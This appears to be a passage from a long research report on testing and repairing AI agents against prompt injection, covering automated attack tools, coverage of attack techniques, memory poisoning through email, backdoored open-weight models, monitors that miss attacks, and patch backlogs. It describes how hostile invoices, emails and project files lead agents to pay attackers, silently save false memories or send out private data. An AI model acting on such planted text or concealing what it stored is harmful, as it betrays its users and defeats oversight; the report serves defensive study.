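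The last column is better evidence that variety matters. PIPETTE's collection for Qwen3-4B was the largest, with 8,299 attacks, and it gave the best result in every row, so a large collection is evidently not harmful in itself. Size does not seem to explain the improvement either, because PIPETTE's collection was only 16% larger than PISmith's, yet training on it left less than half as many tasks open to attack.

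He and colleagues also tried to measure variety directly. They had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a set of recurring components. Another model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well those components explained attacks from outside the collection. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer levelled off at about 0.2, PISmith stopped improving early, and PIPETTE reached about 0.6. Nobody has checked the grader against human judgment. He and colleagues also don't claim that poor coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

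Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, explain why a test with poor coverage can be misleading. Suppose that attacks fall into several classes, and let *R*<sub>*c*</sub> be the share of scenarios in which an agent holds out against a determined attacker who uses only class *c*. An attacker who can choose will use whichever class works best, so what matters is the lowest *R*<sub>*c*</sub> among all the classes. A test that tries only some of them, the set *S*, finds the lowest value in *S*, and

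min<sub>*c* in *S*</sub> *R*<sub>*c*</sub> ≥ min<sub>all *c*</sub> *R*<sub>*c*</sub>.

If an agent resists five classes of attack in 95% of scenarios and a sixth class in 40%, a test that omits the sixth will give a figure of 95%. More attempts within the first five classes won't correct this.

Automated attackers may miss flaws even when they can adapt. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model resisted in only 36%. Without the restriction, the attacker could also have used that technique, but it apparently never explored it fully.

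Damianakis and Psounis's tool, AutoPI, works through a published catalogue of 34 techniques divided into 132 variants. For each scenario, a Qwen model writes one attack for every variant and then reworks the failures. In tests against another Qwen model, this broke 42.9% of scenarios, with successes from 31 of the 34 techniques. When the researchers instead used the same 529 attempts per scenario to rework one strong attack, they broke 67.0% of scenarios but with only 20 techniques, a loss of variety that the success rate doesn't measure.

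The most successful rival tool, Climbing the Hill, broke 84.1% of scenarios, but more than 99% of its successes used the same technique. Such a tool is useful for checking whether anybody can break in, but much less useful for producing training data, because a model trained on the results may learn to resist that technique and little else.

Damianakis and Psounis argue that testers should report coverage alongside the success rate, and should reward automated attackers for finding different attacks. The argument seems right, although their evidence overstates the advantage of their own tool, AutoPI. It works from the same catalogue of techniques they use to score coverage, and it had more successes to count than some of its rivals. When they compared equal numbers of successes, its lead over the best rival shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the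 catalogue, one rival did as well or better across all scenarios.

Laboratories have started to take coverage seriously. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards the automated attacker it uses on Gemini 4 for new techniques rather than new wordings. They also report that early versions of a Claude model at Anthropic learned to recognise prompt injections in tool results but, because of a gap in the training attacks, became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had pasted in.

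### Checking whether an attack worked

The invented firm can't use GPT-Red, so it would probably test its office agent with a tool it can buy or download. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four of these tools: Promptfoo, Dreadnode, DeepTeam and Microsoft's PyRIT. The researchers ran each tool three times in 46 scenarios built around ten open-source applications, including an email assistant, an online shop and a trading agent.

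To judge whether an attack had worked, Zhou and colleagues wrote a separate check for each scenario that searched the application's records for evidence that the agent had broken a specific rule. They did not rely on the tools' own verdicts because an agent may write that it has disclosed private data when it hasn't, or may do harm elsewhere in the system that its reply doesn't mention.

In one run, a banking assistant read a hostile invoice, selected the attacker as the payee and asked the user to confirm the payment. Someone judging only by the assistant's reply could easily have wrongly concluded that the attack had worked, but Zhou and colleagues counted it as a failure because no money had moved. The firm would probably still want to know about it, because a busy employee might have confirmed the payment.

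The study compares the tools on verified successes, so it shows why independent checks matter but not how often each tool misjudges its own attacks. Zhou and colleagues do cite an earlier comparison of chatbot scanners, which found problems with how reliably they detected successful attacks.

Even by the independent checks, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and PyRIT each succeeded in only 25.4% of runs, and DeepTeam in 21.0%. Each tool broke between 12 and 15 of the 46 scenarios at least once, and together they broke 18. All four broke the same 12, so a firm would have gained little from adding a second tool.

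No tool broke any of the other 28 scenarios. The agents may have been secure or the tools may have been weak, and Zhou and colleagues warn against assuming the former. The agents ran on fairly old models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a better attacker would probably have broken more. The tools were also limited to ten messages in a conversation or a single piece of planted text. Cost was hardly the obstacle, since the recorded model use for a PyRIT run came to less than two cents. So a clean report from one of these tools is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

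### When attackers automate too

Wallace and colleagues hope that GPT-Red has started a "flywheel", in which practicing against a more robust model makes the attacker stronger, and its attacks then make the next model more robust. OpenAI calls this a form of self-improvement for safety.

There is some evidence that automated attackers can find flaws before human ones do. OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2, and resistance to attacks has improved from model to model. In smaller experiments, attackers that kept learning produced more robust defenders than attackers that stayed the same. During training, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defenders learned to resist an approach and recovered when the attacker found another.

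But the flywheel may slow down, because an attacker learns from its successes and a very robust defender allows few of them. He and colleagues mention this as a possible obstacle to a second round with PIPETTE, since an attacker that started from the original model might succeed too rarely against the hardened one to learn much. Training could then stall even though a different attacker would still find flaws. The flywheel also gives defenders a lasting advantage only if attackers improve more slowly, and attackers can automate too.

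OpenAI has better access to its models than any outsider does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that GPT-Red works too well to release. Withholding it probably helps, but attackers have other options. Even without special training as an attacker, GPT-5.5 did much better than the average human attack once it could practise on its target. AutoPI has public code, needs no inside access to the target and uses an attacking model that anyone can download. Attackers who practise on a hosted service do risk getting caught, since each failed attempt could alert the provider.

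The difference in computing power is very large, but it may matter less than it seems. The main AutoPI run made about 305,000 attempts, more than all the participants in Gray Swan's second competition made in three weeks. It used 96 hours of chip time, equivalent to four days on one chip. OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks used more than 7,000 times as much, though on a different type of chip. OpenAI's computing has one advantage over an attacker's, because one improvement to the model protects every customer. However, OpenAI has to look for all the serious flaws, while an attacker can stop after finding one that works.

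Cheap automated attacks still achieve little against the most robust models. Damianakis and Psounis also ran AutoPI against Claude Haiku 5.5, with up to 529 attempts in each of 97 scenarios, and it succeeded in six. A single ready-made attack had already succeeded in four, so hundreds of further attempts per scenario added only two. This is a good result for the defender, though a stronger attacking model might have done better.

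Instead of attacking Haiku 5.5, attackers can run an automated tool against many products and pursue only those where it finds flaws, such as an agent that runs on an older model or one that its owner has connected to too many systems. The laboratories have to defend every product they sell, and a firm can't choose who attacks it. Automation therefore seems likely to help the large laboratories find flaws in their newest models before human attackers do. But it may help attackers find flaws first when a small firm keeps an older model in service and tests it with an off-the-shelf tool.

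## What can a test before launch not see?

More skilled testers make a test more thorough, but it still covers only one version of a system, in one setting, against the kinds of attack the test's designers had in mind. It can miss a flaw because the system changes afterwards, because the test copy differs from the real installation, or because the flaw comes from how sound parts combine. Real attackers may also start from a different position than the testers assumed, or use a kind of attack that nobody had thought of.

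Researchers published examples of nearly all of these in July and August 2026. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes four results from July: a browser assistant that other programs could control, an email that plants false memories in an agent, a model that researchers corrupted for under $100, and links to outside services that keep changing after a company has approved them. The Next Web argues that the model behaves properly in all four cases and that the failure is in what surrounds it. This fits the browser assistant and the changing links but not the corrupted model. The false memories also depend on a failure in the agent itself, which better training might prevent.

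### The system changes after the test

A connector links an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to an outside service, such as Gmail or Slack. The security company PromptArmor reports in *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* that 931 of the 2,517 connectors it tracked (37%) changed between mid-May and the end of June. Their owners added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 of the descriptions that influence when a model uses a tool. The Dropbox connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could.

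The nine minutes in the title refer to all the connectors together. A single connector changed about once every 16 days on average, and most did not change at all. Many of the changes were probably harmless. Only 21 connectors, fewer than 1%, gained the ability to create, edit or delete data that they could previously only read. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors these changes.

However, a firm usually connects several services. If the invented office agent used five connectors, each with an independent 37% chance of changing within six weeks of the test, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one changed in that time. It was wrong to assume that approving a connector means approving a fixed set of powers. No test before launch could have caught this change, because testing took place in May and the tool first appeared in June.

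Some changes add a new way to influence the model. ChatGPT introduced a field that lets a connector's owner put instructions directly into the model's input. No connector used it in early May, but 283 did by the end of June. A new model version can also be weaker in some respects than the one before, as Mythos 5.1 seemed to be.

### The test copy differs from the real installation

Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports that the security company Varonis found a critical flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service that companies use to build customer service chatbots and voice assistants. Someone who had compromised one chatbot could use the flaw to monitor its conversations, impersonate it and, in some cases, interfere with the same customer's other chatbots.

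Permission to edit one chatbot could give an attacker power over others, contrary to what had been assumed. PointGuard AI's *One Permission Turns Google Dialogflow CX Into a Rogue Agent* explains that all the chatbots in a Google Cloud project ran in the same environment by default. The danger was narrower than the headlines suggest, because the attacker first needed editing rights. The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) adds that the flaw only affected organisations that had added their own code to their chatbots. Neither Varonis nor Google knew of any attack that had used the flaw.

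A company that tested one chatbot in an otherwise empty project would have missed the most serious part of the problem, because there was no second chatbot to reach. Google could have caught it before launch by putting two chatbots in a project and trying to control one from the other. A customer could have run the same test, but would have needed some reason to doubt that Google kept the chatbots apart.

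Imitation tools also omit some of what real tools do. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and found that 189 appeared to call a second AI service. If testers replace such a connector with a simple imitation, they learn nothing about what the second service does with the firm's data.

### Sound parts combine badly

Kiro is Amazon's programming tool, with an AI agent that helps write and edit code. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes a flaw that could send private data from a programmer's computer to an attacker. For the attack to work, the programmer had to open a hostile project in a particular way and then send the agent a message of any kind.

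The security company Mindgard, which found the flaw, says trust failed across the whole sequence of steps. Text in the project influenced the agent, which read private data and wrote it into the tool's settings. Another feature then used those settings to contact an outside server. Each step has legitimate uses. A programming agent has to read the project it is working on, and programmers may well want it to change settings. The mistake was assuming that features that are safe separately are also safe together.

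A test before launch could have caught this by planting hostile text in a project, running the whole product and watching for unexpected outgoing traffic. Testing one feature at a time probably would have missed it. Amazon fixed the flaw in January, before Mindgard's findings appeared in August. In June it fixed another Kiro flaw that let hostile text on a web page make the agent rewrite its own settings and run an attacker's commands. The similarity between the two flaws suggests that the January fix closed one route and left others open.

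Testers cannot try every sequence of tools, because the number of sequences grows much faster than the number of tools. An agent with eight tools can use three different ones in 336 sequences. With 24 tools, as in the enlarged Dropbox connector, there are 12,144. Most of these are harmless or pointless, so testers can concentrate on sequences that start with outside text and end with data leaving the system. But they have to recognise which tools can send data out, and in Kiro's case the route went through a settings file.

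### The attacker starts from somewhere else

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Claude act in the browser for the user. An obvious attacker for its testers to imitate is someone who puts hostile text on a web page. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an attack could also come from the maker of another extension in the same browser. The company Manifold Security found that an extension with access to Claude's website could start any of nine built-in tasks, including three that read the user's email, latest document or calendar. Claude for Chrome did not check that the request came from the user.

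In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task would run silently, and Manifold raised the rating to 9.6. A test in the default mode would therefore understate the danger to anyone who later changed that setting.

The choice of Claude model made no difference, so red teaming the models would have missed the flaw. A conventional security review could have caught it if the reviewers had treated other extensions as possible attackers. Anthropic had good reason to do so by the time of Manifold's report. In April, another company, LayerX, had shown that an extension with no special permissions could control Claude for Chrome, and Anthropic had introduced the nine fixed tasks to limit what other extensions could request.

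An attacker may also have corrupted the model before testing begins. The Next Web reports that Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep corrupted an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, in about an hour for less than £75. Ten bad training examples were enough to make it write code with a security hole, even for prompts that were not in its training data. Testers of prompt injection usually assume that the model is sound and only its input is hostile, which would be wrong for a firm that had downloaded such a model.

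A test before launch might catch a corrupted model that often writes insecure code, if someone reviewed the code carefully. It would be much less likely to catch a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under particular conditions, such as when the input contains a certain phrase. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. Trying all trillion possible sequences would take more than 2,700 years at a million tests a day.

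Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not need more documents, although the backdoors were simple and produced only low-stakes behaviour. Examining the model itself may be more promising than guessing the triggers that activate a backdoor, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that no reliable detection method exists yet. It also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model, so for now poisoning is mainly a danger that testers cannot rule out.

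### Nobody had thought of the attack

An attack that nobody has thought of cannot be documented, so the closest recent example is an attack on an agent's memory, the notes that some agents keep from one session to the next. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied whether a single email could plant a false memory. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the memory, gave the user no sign of this in its reply, and was influenced by the memory in a later session.

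When the agent checked email in the background, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked the agent to check email, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Zhang and colleagues put the emails straight into a test mailbox, so the emails did not go through spam filters. But The Next Web describes an experiment in which such emails got past ordinary spam filters, and the agent saved the attacker's instructions more than half the time.

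Earlier tests ended too soon to catch an attack that works through an agent's saved memory. Zhang and colleagues point out that AgentDojo, the framework CAISI used for its hijacking tests, doesn't support persistent memory. Suppose an office agent reads a hostile email on Monday and saves a false address for a client. Testers who check Monday's outgoing mail will find nothing wrong and record a failed attack. On Friday an employee asks the agent to send the client a contract, and the agent sends it to the attacker.

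*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested five agents with four models and found similar results. The agents stored about 98% of the false memories, and these later influenced their behaviour about 60% of the time. A defence that restricted what the agents saved and screened what they retrieved made the attack much less successful.

Memory poisoning was not completely new. Torres and colleagues cite earlier attacks, but in most of these the attacker could alter the memory directly or talk to the agent. A test before launch could therefore have caught the email version if somebody had thought to combine hostile email with memory and test over several sessions. This is much easier to see in hindsight, and there may well be other combinations that no current test includes.

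### What theory adds

Around 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can show a program has bugs but never that it has none. One of his examples was a circuit that multiplies two 27-digit binary numbers. Trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years, so testers could only try a sample. Dijkstra thought programmers should instead use a program's structure to prove it correct.

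People can check some parts of an agent product completely. For example, a rule that stops client files from going to unapproved addresses may be simple enough. Nobody can do this for a large language model, because it accepts far more inputs than Dijkstra's circuit and its structure is not as clear to reason from.

In 2023 Wolf and colleagues went further in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, if a model retains any probability of a bad behaviour, some prompt will bring it out. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a bad component and a good one:

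*P* = α*P*<sub>bad</sub> + (1 − α)*P*<sub>good</sub>.

The weight α may be tiny. But a language model continues text in the manner in which it began, so each sentence of a prompt that fits the bad component better shifts the balance towards it. In simplified form, if each sentence is *e*<sup>β</sup> times as likely under the bad component as under the good one, the odds in favour of the bad component after *n* sentences are

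α/(1 − α) × *e*<sup>β*n*</sup>.

If α is above zero, a long enough prompt can make these odds as high as the attacker likes. With α at one in a million and β at 1, 14 sentences give roughly even odds and 19 give a probability of more than 99%. If further training reduced α to one in a billion, the attacker would need only about seven more sentences.

These assumptions only partly fit deployed systems. A real model is not literally a mixture of two others, and there is no established way to measure α in a commercial model. The two components also have to remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, which may not hold for a model trained to resist long hostile prompts. Someone attacking an office agent controls only part of the input, which comes after the maker's own instructions. Wolf and colleagues found that a prompt that works still exists despite such instructions, but it has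 to be longer.

More importantly, the proof shows that a working prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it. The low success rates against the newest models are consistent with the theorem if working prompts have become harder to find. The theorem also covers only what the model writes. No prompt can make the office agent send a file if the mail system blocks it, unless the mail system also has a flaw. The proof is therefore a good reason to expect some remaining risk in the model, but it doesn't imply that every system built on the model is insecure.

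### Testing after launch

Companies can keep testing after launch, run bug bounties and monitor what their agents do, and this catches some of what earlier tests miss. Varonis reported the Dialogflow CX flaw through Google's reward programme, Mindgard reported the Kiro flaw to Amazon, and LayerX and Manifold both found weaknesses in Claude for Chrome. Google and Amazon fixed their products before the flaws became public.

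Outside researchers are particularly useful for finding mistaken assumptions about the attacker, because they don't have to share the maker's assumptions. They can also examine each new version. The Hacker News unpacked the July release of Claude for Chrome and confirmed that Manifold's findings still applied, eight versions after the one Manifold first reported on. But users are already exposed while the researchers search, as they were with EchoLeak.

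A prize that nobody wins is weak evidence that a system is secure. *This security company is offering $10,000* (Cawley, 2026) describes a public challenge in November to hack a tool that protects AI agents. If no one succeeds, the tool may be secure, or $10,000 may be too little to interest the people who could break it. Criminals who expect to earn more than that by exploiting a flaw also have little reason to report it.

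The evidence on monitoring is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested AgentDoG, a monitor that reviews the full record of an agent's actions. It missed 93% of the memory attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on Claude Code. A simpler measure, in which the user asks the agent what it checked and what it did, cut the attack's success rate from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, but only from 48.2% to 23.2% on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. This requires somebody to read the answer, which is less likely when the agent is working in the background.

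Tracking connectors, as PromptArmor does, can show that a system has changed, but someone still has to find out whether the change made it less secure. How often a firm should repeat its tests depends on what the agent is allowed to do.

The customer's own installation is harder for outsiders to test. A bounty hunter can study Google's or Amazon's product but has no right to attack the small firm's mailbox. The firm's combination of connectors may also be unusual. Claude's directory had 535 connectors at the end of June, so there are about 360 billion ways to choose five. Many firms will choose the same popular ones, and someone has a fair chance of finding a flaw in those combinations. The firm may be the only one able to test a rarer combination.

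A backdoor aimed at a single customer would be even harder to find. Outside researchers who examined the same model would probably never use the trigger. Monitoring would show nothing unusual until the trigger appeared, so the first sign of the backdoor could be the theft.

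## How fast can a flaw be repaired once a test has found it?

Finding a flaw helps only if someone repairs it, and the time available depends on whether attackers know about it. While a flaw is secret, an attacker has to find it independently, which in the older studies of ordinary software often took years or never happened. Once it is public, attackers only have to build a working attack. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, quotes an adviser at the security firm Recorded Future who puts the average time to exploit a flaw at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 hours in 2025. This is only a rough guide to how quickly developers must repair a flaw, because Recorded Future sells information about threats and the average can only include flaws that attackers did exploit.

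Releasing a repair can reveal a flaw, because attackers can work backwards from the change. An Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, mentions Google's finding that criminals now use language models to do this. The problem mainly affects programs that customers install themselves, since the maker of a hosted product can repair its own servers first.

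### Four kinds of repair

Suppose a test shows that a hostile calendar invitation can make the office agent email a client file to an outsider. There are four main ways to respond. The speeds in the table are rough estimates because makers rarely publish how long each kind of repair takes.

| Repair | Speed | What it stops | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the software around the model | A day to several months | One specific error, often completely | The update may break something else |
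| Add or update a filter | Probably hours or days | Text similar to known attacks | Legitimate text gets blocked |
| Retrain the model | Probably weeks or months | Many related attacks, but not all | The model may refuse ordinary work |
| Remove a permission | Minutes, if the customer controls it | Every attack that needs the permission | The agent can no longer do that job |

A patch works well if the flaw is a specific error in the code. For example, a test might show that an attacker can use a calendar invitation to make an AI agent email out a file. If the agent's mail tool skipped the approval step for tasks that came from a calendar, a programmer could restore that step, and the attacker could not get around it by rewording the invitation. But if the agent sent the file simply because the model followed the instructions in the invitation, there is no faulty line of code to correct.

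A filter is a separate program that checks text before the model reads it. The maker can update it quickly because the model doesn't have to change, but the model remains just as easy to mislead. Suppose the model obeys 10% of hostile invitations, and an updated filter stops 99% of those with the known wording but only 40% of those with new wordings. Attacks would then succeed 0.1% of the time with the known wording and 6% of the time with new ones. Testers who repeated the original attack would see a hundredfold improvement, even though an attacker who reworded it would still succeed 60% as often as before.

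Retraining changes the model itself, so it can also help against wordings that nobody has tried yet. How much it helps depends on how closely a new attack resembles the training examples. Even after extensive training on GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted little more than half of the attacks in its hardest test. Retraining is also slow, because the maker has to collect examples, train the model and check that it hasn't become worse at other things.

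Makers often combine these repairs. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining its classifiers, the models that act as filters. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers attacked again after each round of repairs.

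By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many warnings while developing it. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. The repairs therefore seem to have done more than block a few known wordings, but they took about three months of repeated attacks. The result may not apply to prompt injection, where an attacker can practise on one account and then send the finished attack to somebody else's agent.

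### How a filter gets in the way of ordinary work

Even a fairly accurate filter can block far more legitimate text than hostile text, because most text is legitimate. Suppose the firm receives 1,000 legitimate emails and one hostile one a day. If the filter catches 90% of hostile emails and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones, it will block about ten legitimate emails a day, and about 8% of the emails it blocks will be hostile. Employees who keep finding client emails among the blocked ones will probably start releasing blocked emails without checking them, or ask for a looser filter.

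Filters are especially likely to block emails about security by mistake. A filter that relied on phrases typical of attacks, as Google's web search did at first, might block a consultant's warning about prompt injection.

Retraining can cause a similar problem. Business emails often contain legitimate instructions, such as a client's request for a contract by Friday. A model that learned to ignore every instruction in an email would resist prompt injection well but be a poor office agent. The training with GPT-Red guarded against this by also requiring the defender to finish its task.

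Removing a permission avoids most of these errors of judgment, because it doesn't matter what the email says if the agent cannot send files. But the software that enforces the permission can have flaws too. Rankiteo's *Claude Code’s Network Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes User Credentials and Source Code* describes a setting in Anthropic's programming agent that was meant to block all outgoing connections but allowed them all. Anthropic repaired this in November 2025, but the same release still contained another way around the restrictions. A firm that removes a permission should therefore test whether the agent can still use it.

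### Repair times in public cases

The fastest well-documented repair followed tests of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. CAISI had early access and then attacked the released version in July 2025. It found two new flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in.

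The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the two conventional flaws useless to an attacker. Then they combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, and the whole sequence worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. It doesn't say what it changed, but repairing any necessary step would have stopped that sequence, so the quick repair isn't evidence that OpenAI had made the model much harder to hijack.

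Because ChatGPT Agent had only come out that month, users had been exposed for a few weeks at most. Other OpenAI repairs seem to have taken longer:

- SecurityWeek describes AgentForger, a flaw that let an attacker set up a hidden agent with access to services the user had already connected. The security company Zenity reported it on 4 June 2026 and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, with a weekend in between.
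- The security company Aurascape (2025) reported a flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode on 4 August 2025. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and repaired it within two weeks.
- ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, which launched in February 2025. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported the repair in September, so some users may have been exposed for months, though it is unclear how much of that time came after the report to OpenAI.

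Microsoft took four to five months to repair EchoLeak, partly for organisational reasons, which may affect the speed of a repair as much as technical difficulty does. CAISI was already working closely with OpenAI when it reported the ChatGPT Agent flaws, whereas an unknown researcher may first have to persuade someone to read the report.

These published cases probably make repairs look faster than they usually are. Researchers tend to publish after a repair, so unrepaired flaws are missing, and both sides have reason to publicise a quick repair.

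Repairs before launch leave no users exposed. According to VentureBeat, 16 specialists in biological safety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent during testing, and 16 of them exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI's engineers had fixes in place before the launch. CAISI found its two flaws less than a month after the launch.

### The backlog of findings

A maker can repair two flaws in a day, but automated testing may find hundreds at once. The best evidence of how this affects repair comes from ordinary software, particularly curl, the data transfer program that Mythos searched for flaws in the spring.

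Stenberg (2026), curl's lead developer, writes in *The pressure* that in May the project was receiving security reports at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day. They were harder to dismiss because they were much better than earlier AI-written reports, many of which had described flaws that did not exist. In October, curl received about ten new reports a day for several days, according to Stenberg's weekly message of 24 October.

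According to slides for a talk by Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a flaw is usually quick to repair once the developers have confirmed it. Most of the work is understanding each report and deciding whether the bug is a security problem, which takes hours to days. If ten reports a day took four hours each, five people would have to work full time just to assess them.

*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that the curl project would handle flaws of low and medium severity in public from 26 October. This lets anyone help assess and repair them, but it also shows attackers each flaw before a repair exists. Stenberg says the developers were overloaded and had to do something to survive. The choice seems reasonable because more than 90% of reports in recent years were quickly judged to be below high severity, and secrecy helps less if others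 can easily find the same flaws.

There is some sign that other people can now find the same flaws independently. On 5 November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, remarked that somebody else would probably have found them if the service had not, because so many people have capable tools. If so, the rediscovery rates in the older studies are now too low, and makers have less time to repair a flaw while it is still secret.

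Only five of the 45 were vulnerabilities. Stenberg classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. Ignoring such reports would still be risky, because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. The project had not seen a flaw of that severity between October 2023 and at least this May.

Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The figures for May come from a message on an Openwall mailing list (Openwall, 2026).

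| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the projects' developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 findings a day and developers repaired about three. At that pace, developers would need almost four years to repair the findings already reported, even if Anthropic stopped searching. Anthropic had 37,966 candidates in total, most of which no outside security firm had reviewed.

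The backlog of serious flaws is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the findings to developers without an independent check, and the curl results suggest that developers may class many such findings as ordinary bugs. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced repairs. But the repair rate is low for serious flaws too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that developers had repaired 75 of the 530 high-severity or critical flaws it had told them about, and that some had asked it to slow down. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few flaws had been repaired, and criticised Anthropic for withholding details that outsiders would need to check its figures.

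Companies that repair their own code seem to work faster than volunteers. Anthropic says that business customers used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The security officer of the software company Gremlin told Zorz (2026), in *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead*, that its team had handled about nine times as many vulnerabilities with the same staff. Both figures come from the companies themselves, but it makes sense that paid staff who know the code can work faster. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, which the invented firm could not do.

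The public record of flaws is also falling behind. The US standards agency NIST (2026) runs a database that adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still could not keep up. In April it began prioritising the entries with the greatest potential for widespread harm and took most of its older backlog off the schedule. Hendrix and Faler report that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025.

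Some entries in the official database of software flaws are fictional. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 entries from one source and found that AI had invented 54 of the flaws. A security team that patches in order of severity could waste time on flaws like these before it fixes a real one.

### Hurried patches and the November 2026 outages

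Faster patching also has drawbacks. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that organisations are racing to patch flaws that AI tools have uncovered, and that this can cause new faults.

The NSA outage has the clearest link to patching. In October, officials called for urgent updates to PHP, a programming language that many websites use, after AI helped to find serious flaws in it. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after this patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The NSA said only that a classified network had gone offline during scheduled routine maintenance. The two statements are compatible, since maintenance may well include patching.

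The evidence that hurried patching caused the other outages is weaker. Microsoft attributed its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. It did not say what the fix was for, and said AI had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug, and Apple cited an internal update. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers reports that banks also blamed hurried repairs of flaws found by AI. The government and most of the companies involved said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Hurried patching probably caused at least one of the outages, but it would be a mistake to blame it for all of them.

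*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to former security officials, pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime. Whether to spend a day testing a patch depends on the risk of an outage and the risk of a break-in. Suppose an update has a 3% chance of causing an outage if a firm installs it immediately and a 1% chance if the firm tests it for a day first. If an outage would cost $50,000, waiting saves $1,000 on average in outage costs. If a break-in would cost $500,000, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in that day is below 0.2%. The chance could easily be higher for a server that anyone can reach over the internet and that has a flaw criminals are already exploiting, so installing the patch immediately may be right despite the greater risk of an outage.

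### Who finds out about a repair

It can be unclear who should repair a flaw in an AI product. If a hostile invitation gets the office agent to send out a client file, the maker of the model could train it to resist, the maker of the agent could require approval for outgoing files, and the firm could restrict which files the agent can open. Each could reasonably regard the problem as someone else's. Responsibility is clearest when the flaw is a specific error in one company's code, and such flaws are also the most likely to get a CVE entry.

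Even when a flaw has an entry in the CVE catalogue, customers may not find it. Rankiteo reports that the entry for the faulty setting in Claude Code named a component rather than Claude Code itself, and that the other flaw had no entry. A firm that searched the catalogue for Claude Code could have concluded that there was no fix to install.

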